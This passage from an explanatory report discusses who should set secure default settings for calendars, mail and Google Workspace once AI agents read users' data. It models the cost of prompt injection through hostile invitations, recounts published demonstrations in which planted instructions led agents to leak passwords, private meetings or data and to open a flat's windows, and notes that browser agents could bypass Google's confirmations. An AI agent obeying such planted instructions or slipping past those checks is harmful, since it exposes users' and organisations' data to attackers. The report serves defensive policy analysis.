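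Staff also get 4,000 hostile invitations a year, and the setting would keep 90% of them, or 3,600, off the calendar. If one in 2,000 of those would have led to a fraud, with an average loss of £5,000, the setting saves £9,000 a year. That is less than the setting costs, so the administrator should keep the default.

Then 400 of the staff start using an agent that reads their calendar every morning. Their share of the 3,600 hostile invitations is 1,440. If one in 20 contains a planted instruction, the agents would read 72 of these instructions a year. If they obey 2% of them, the company would suffer 1.44 successful attacks a year. At £10,000 each, the setting now saves another £14,400 a year.

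| Yearly effect of the stricter setting | Without agents | With 400 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost or delayed meetings | −£12,000 | −£12,000 |
| Fraud against people avoided | £9,000 | £9,000 |
| Attacks on agents avoided | £0 | £14,400 |
| Total | −£3,000 | £11,400 |

The setting pays for itself only if the agents obey more than about 0.42% of planted instructions. At the 0.13% calculated earlier for Claude Opus 5, it would lose the company about £2,100 a year. But if attackers had refined their invitations until half of them worked, 36 attacks would succeed, costing £360,000. The administrator has no good way to find out which rate applies.

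The setting also helps less if the agents read email, because they will find most of the invitations there. If the setting keeps only a quarter of the planted instructions from the agents, the saving from attacks on agents falls to £3,600, and the setting is worth £600 a year overall.

The administrator can do better by treating groups differently, which Google's August 2026 controls allow. Suppose 100 recruiters and salespeople get half of the genuine first invitations but only a tenth of the hostile ones. If those 100 keep the old setting, then even without agents, the stricter setting costs the other 900 people £6,000 a year and saves them £8,100. The administrator can pick out those 100 people, which Google could not easily have done.

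### What each party knows and can change

Five parties can affect a default like this one.

| Party | What it knows | What it can change | What acting costs it | Who suffers if it does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product's maker | How many hostile items arrive, across all customers | The default for everyone | Complaints, and perhaps less use of the product | Mainly its customers |
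| Agent's maker | How often its agent obeys planted instructions | What the model receives, which tools it has and when it asks | Development work and a less convenient agent | The agent's users and the people who write to them |
| Administrator | Which staff deal with outsiders and which files are secret | Settings for the organisation, within the vendor's limits | Time, and complaints from staff | The organisation, its staff and its customers |
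| User | Whether they expected a message | Their own settings and individual approvals | Attention | The user and often colleagues |
| Regulator | What companies report, and little about any one office | The legal minimum for every company | Years of drafting and enforcement | The public |

The product's maker can change the most with the least work. Thota and Calder (2026) say in *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* that Google Workspace has 4 billion users and 13 million organisations. If one administrator in each organisation spent an hour finding and changing a setting, the total would be 13 million hours. Google could change the default once, and the change would also reach people with personal accounts, who have no administrator.

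That reach also means that a mistake can harm many people. If a stricter calendar default caused one user in 100 to miss one meeting a year, people would miss 40 million meetings a year, and many of them would have no agent to protect. The maker also has a stronger incentive to prevent missed meetings than to prevent fraud, because customers who miss meetings will complain about the calendar, while customers who lose money to a fraudster may never connect the loss with a default setting.

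The agent's maker can change its defaults without inconveniencing people who have no agent. It also controls things that no mailbox setting affects, such as whether hidden text reaches the model and whether a reply loads remote images. However, it can't stop a stranger's invitation from arriving, and it may not know whether the sender is in the user's contacts. Some agents, such as OpenClaw, have no vendor in control, because anyone can run a copy and change its settings.

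Administrators can make distinctions that neither company could make for them. For example, an administrator can block Gemini in Workspace Studio, a tool for automating tasks, from using Drive files labelled "Financial". Google says an agent tricked into looking for financial data then cannot retrieve those files. The rule depends on someone at the organisation knowing which files should have the label.

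Many small organisations have no full-time administrator, and vendors can use the administrator's role to shift responsibility to the customer. Google's terms for the business edition of Gemini Enterprise make the customer "solely responsible for configuring these agents". That is fair for decisions such as which mailbox to connect, but less fair when the customer has no setting to change, as was probably the case for Copilot customers when researchers found the EchoLeak vulnerability.

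Users know things that nobody else does, such as whether they asked a supplier to send a new invoice, so they are the right people to approve a particular payment. They are poorly suited to managing defaults, though, because most never open the settings menu. The harm from a bad setting also often falls on someone else. When the personnel manager in the earlier example shared a pay spreadsheet too widely, she exposed the salaries of 600 people who had no say in the decision.

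Regulators have a reason to step in because whoever picks the setting may not bear the harm it causes. A rule for all vendors also means that no company loses customers by being the only strict one. The drawback is that regulation is slow. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's main law on the security of software and connected devices, in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the Act's duties apply only from December 2027. A law that listed safe settings in 2022 would probably have left out agents.

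### When two companies share the problem

If one company makes both the product and the agent, it alone is responsible for fixing problems between them. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak on its own servers because it made the mailbox, the search and the assistant. When the makers are different, each can wait for the other to act. For example, either Telegram or OpenClaw could have stopped link previews from leaking an agent's data, but neither did so by default.

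One good argument for giving the product's maker the main responsibility for defaults is that it can set one rule for every agent that connects. Google already reserves the right to cut off outside developers who break its data policy. But the maker often sells its own agent, and it could use security as a reason to give competing agents worse access.

Google's announcement of 24 November 2026 supports both sides. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) introduced two official routes for agents that use Workspace data:

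- MCP servers, which Google runs and which offer agents a set of ready-made tools for Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks
- a command-line interface (CLI), a program for agents that work in a terminal on a developer's computer or server

Both new routes have built-in user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls. Until now, many agents have used REST APIs, the interfaces Google built for ordinary software, which give an app whatever access the user has granted. With the new routes, Google also checks each request against the organisation's permissions and data protection rules, according to KBY Technologies' *Google Workspace AI Agents*. Administrators can view, audit and revoke the agents that staff have connected.

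In May, Google's *agent tools and security updates for workspace developers* (2026) had raised concerns about abuse of the company's interfaces and "unintended large-scale data egress", meaning that agents might accidentally move large amounts of data out of Workspace.

### Which agents have to use Google's routes

From 1 February 2027, Google's terms will require outside agents to use the new routes. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, quotes the clause, which covers any tool that uses an AI model or "is or is driven by an AI Agent". Developers may not disguise an agent to avoid the rule. Software without AI, such as a nightly backup, can keep using the REST APIs.

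*Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) and KBY Technologies both report that agents may use either MCP or the CLI, but the clause that Smith quotes requires "a Google MCP" and doesn't mention the CLI. Google plainly means to allow both, since it launched the CLI for agents on the same day, but a developer who relies on the CLI would want the contract to allow it explicitly.

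Smith thinks the definition is so broad that it could include a personal script that sends someone's own inbox to a language model. KBY Technologies points out that Google's announcement leaves open whether the rule covers Google's own agents or agents that operate a web browser. Browser agents matter because they sign in as the user and click the same buttons. If developers find the new routes too limiting, some may switch to browser agents, which would bypass the new confirmations and be harder for an administrator to see.

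Enforcement begins with developers declaring that their software uses AI. From February, Google will also hold agents that still call the REST APIs to its lowest usage tier. Faisal (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail*, reports that this tier allows 5,000 requests a day for each project and product, and that more than 99% of active developers already stay within it. An agent with 100 users could make 50 Gmail requests a day for each user within this limit. The limit will therefore restrain large companies much more than small ones. Google's right to remove developers' access or suspend their accounts is a greater risk for small developers.

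The terms also restrict what an agent keeps. According to Smith, developers must delete Workspace data when a user disconnects, and Google can bar them from storing material derived from it, such as search indexes and user profiles, for more than 30 days. This leaves less old mail for an attacker to steal from an agent's developer, but an assistant that answers questions about last year's contracts may have to rebuild its index every month.

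### What strangers can still send

The new rules mostly govern what agents may do with Workspace data. They do not change who can put a message in a mailbox or an event on a calendar.

| Step | What Google's rules add | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | Nothing | Strangers can send email, invitations and documents as before |
| Retrieval | Checks on permissions and data protection rules | An agent can read a stranger's message, or a file shared too widely |
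| Interpretation | No required defence | The model can follow a planted instruction |
| Action | Confirmation of some actions, and no sending of email for most developers | An agent can create or delete calendar events and send Chat messages |
| Route out | Confirmation before sending email or changing who can open a file | Data can leave in an event, a Chat message or an image in the agent's own app |

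The limit on sending email is probably the most useful protection. Smith found that Google's Gmail server lets an agent search mail and write drafts, but only Google's partners get tools to send, reply or forward. If "Dan" persuaded an ordinary developer's agent to reveal the company's passwords, as in the Varonis demonstration, the passwords would end up in a draft that the user would still have to send.

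The Calendar and Chat servers are less restricted, as they can create events and send messages. KBY Technologies lists sending email, changing Drive sharing and making bulk edits as the actions that need confirmation. Creating a single calendar event is not on that list, yet Miggo's demonstration used a new event to reveal a user's private meetings. Google could close this gap by asking for confirmation whenever an event includes someone outside the organisation or copies text from another event.

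Faisal reports that Google refers developers to separate defences, such as Model Armor, for planted instructions. Google also says that its MCP tools return summaries instead of raw data, mainly to save time and computing costs. A summary could leave out hidden text before the outside agent sees it. It could also repeat a false claim from a forged email, and the agent might trust the claim more because it came through Google.

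Google has promised a control that will let administrators and users block agents from reading particular Gmail messages and particular files and folders in Drive, but KBY Technologies found no release date for it. Its value will depend on how people choose the messages. A rule that covered all unknown senders would keep most strangers' instructions away from the agent. If users have to pick messages one by one, the control will protect confidential information in old messages but won't stop an attack in a message that arrives before they can block it.

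### Security rules that also affect competitors

Anthropic's Claude can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages through its connector, but a small developer's agent cannot, even if the user wants it to. Smith reports that Google has not said who qualifies as a partner. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* describes a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the rules could make it harder to build agents.

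Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the new system a toll gate for outside agents, with Google's Gemini already inside. Heavy users will pay from 1 April 2027, at between $0.10 and $0.50 per 1,000 requests. Suppose an agent makes 100 Gmail requests a day for each of 1,000 users, and the first 5,000 requests a day are free. The developer would pay for 95,000 requests, or $9.50 to $47.50 a day, which is roughly $3.50 to $17 per user per year. Most business products could absorb that charge, and it is a much smaller handicap than being unable to send email.

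Limiting sending improves security, because an agent that can only write drafts does less damage when it fails. Google can also inspect a few partners more closely than thousands of developers. But if security is the reason for the limit, Google should publish the tests that partners have to pass, let any developer take them, and require Gemini to pass them too.

### Features that Google turned on in September

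Two months before the announcement, Google had turned on several of its own AI features. Digital Matters' *Gemini Defaults in Google Workspace* (2026) lists four of them, with default settings taken from Google's posts and help pages.

| Feature | Default |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic notes in Google Meet when three or more people attend | On for Business Standard and Business Plus, off for the larger Enterprise plans |
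| Gemini connectors to seven business apps | On for users with access to Gemini |
| Google Pics, an image app | On |
| Gemini desktop app for Windows | On wherever the Gemini app is on |

Administrators can turn each of these off. The image app has little to do with the risks discussed here, but the connectors can give Gemini access to customer records, accounts and project data. The default only allows a connection, since users presumably still have to sign in to each app. Even so, an employee can connect Gemini to a new source of company data before the administrator has considered whether to allow it.

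The note-taker is different because it acts without being asked, following the conversation and writing a summary into a Google Doc. Users can override this setting. A meeting with two guests is enough to start the note-taker, because the host counts as one of the three people required. If one guest is an outsider, their words may end up in a document that Gemini can search later. An outsider could in principle plant an instruction by saying it aloud, although this is an inference from the design, not a demonstrated attack. More likely, the notes will record something confidential and the host will share them without checking.

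The split between plans is hard to defend on security grounds. Customers on Google's Business plans, which are for organisations with up to 300 users, got automatic notes by default, while many larger customers have to opt in. Google may have reasoned that small firms want features that work without setup, and they probably do. But small firms are also less likely to have an administrator who follows product announcements, so the customers with the least expert help have to find out for themselves how to turn the notes off.

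The September features also show the conflict of interest in the November rules. Google requires outside agents to use special routes with extra checks, but turns on its own connectors for everyone with Gemini. Google knows more about Gemini than about outside agents, and it can fix Gemini quickly. That may justify different checks, but it doesn't show that customers want Gemini connected to more of their data by default.

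### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a legal duty about defaults. It requires makers of "products with digital elements" to sell them with a "secure by default configuration", where this is relevant to the risks the maker has identified. A maker and a business customer can agree otherwise for a custom-made product.

The Act came into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The duty to ship secure defaults applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from this duty unless the maker substantially changes them. A company that breaks the main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

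The Act's reach into online services is less clear. A mail program installed on a computer or phone is a product. The Act also covers the maker's remote data processing if the product needs it for one of its functions, so the servers behind a mail app probably count. A service used only in a web browser generally does not count as a product. Many office services offer both an app and a website, with the same settings for each. Google Calendar's invitation setting, for instance, applies in both, so there is a good argument that the duty covers it, but a regulator or court may have to decide.

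Even then, the Act does not specify whether a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations is secure. The maker has to assess the risks and justify its choice. Google could argue that the open default helps people arrange meetings and that Gemini's defences deal with planted instructions. A regulator could respond by citing demonstrations by Nassi and colleagues, in which an invitation led Gemini to open the windows of a flat.

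Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, applies to cloud services directly. It requires providers to manage risks to the systems they use and to limit the effect of incidents on their customers, but it has no equivalent sentence about the default settings those customers receive.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is more relevant to oversharing. Article 25 requires organisations, by default, to process only the personal data they need for each purpose, and to limit who can access it. The duty falls on whoever decides why and how to use the data, which for a staff pay spreadsheet is normally the employer. The employer is therefore responsible for leaving the company-wide sharing link in place, even if Microsoft chose it. The UK kept the same duty after leaving the EU.

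The EU has also updated its compensation rules with a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software supplied as an online service. People can claim for injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. They can't claim for a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone, so the directive would not help a company that paid a false invoice or an employee whose salary leaked. The resident whose windows were opened in the Gemini demonstration could claim only if the attack had also caused physical damage.

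### What official guidance recommends

Britain has no general law requiring office software to have secure defaults. The government's voluntary Software Security Code of Practice, published in 2025 with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls for vendors to follow secure-by-default principles. In its more specific 2023 guidelines for building AI systems, the NCSC says that a system should ideally offer only the most secure setting, and that if users need a choice, the default should protect against common threats. Its advice on prompt injection, described earlier, is that developers should also limit what a system can do.

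These recommendations fit some defaults better than others. Few people will mind if a product blocks remote images in an assistant's replies for everyone. Making "known senders only" the sole calendar option would hurt recruiters, so the milder advice applies there.

The US standards body NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, which federal agencies have to follow but which is only advice for most private companies. One of its controls is to configure systems in "the most restrictive mode consistent with operational requirements". In the invented company of 1,000 people, recruiters have an operational requirement to receive strangers' invitations, but most of their colleagues do not.

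NIST's 2025 report *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which is also advisory, covers attacks on AI models. It suggests that designers assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted sources. It also suggests letting the model interact with such sources only through a narrow, well-defined interface. Google's MCP servers are one such interface, though they currently restrict an agent's actions more than its reading.

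### Dividing the duty

The product's maker should be mainly responsible for setting a safe default, because few others will change it and no other company can change it for everyone. To avoid inconveniencing people who have no agent, the maker can apply the stricter default only to agents. A stranger's email or invitation would still reach the person as it does now, but no agent would receive its text until the person had accepted it or replied.

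This would work even when another company makes the agent. The mail or calendar service already has a record of whether the user has dealt with a sender before, and it can withhold the sender's text from the agent or pass that information along. From February 2027, Google's new servers give it one place to do this for outside agents. Gemini should follow the same default, or Google's rivals will reasonably suspect that the default is meant to hold them back.

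The agent's maker should handle what happens after the text arrives, including hidden text, remote images and requests for approval. It should also publish how often its agent obeys planted instructions in a realistic mailbox. Without that figure, an administrator cannot do the calculation for the company of 1,000 people, in which the answer changed at an obedience rate of 0.42%.

Administrators can then focus on exceptions, such as the 100 recruiters and salespeople, and on who needs which files. Users should decide only about particular messages and actions that they can realistically judge. Regulators can let a vendor choose its default calendar setting but require it to explain why that setting is safe when an agent is reading, and to apply the same standard to its own agent.
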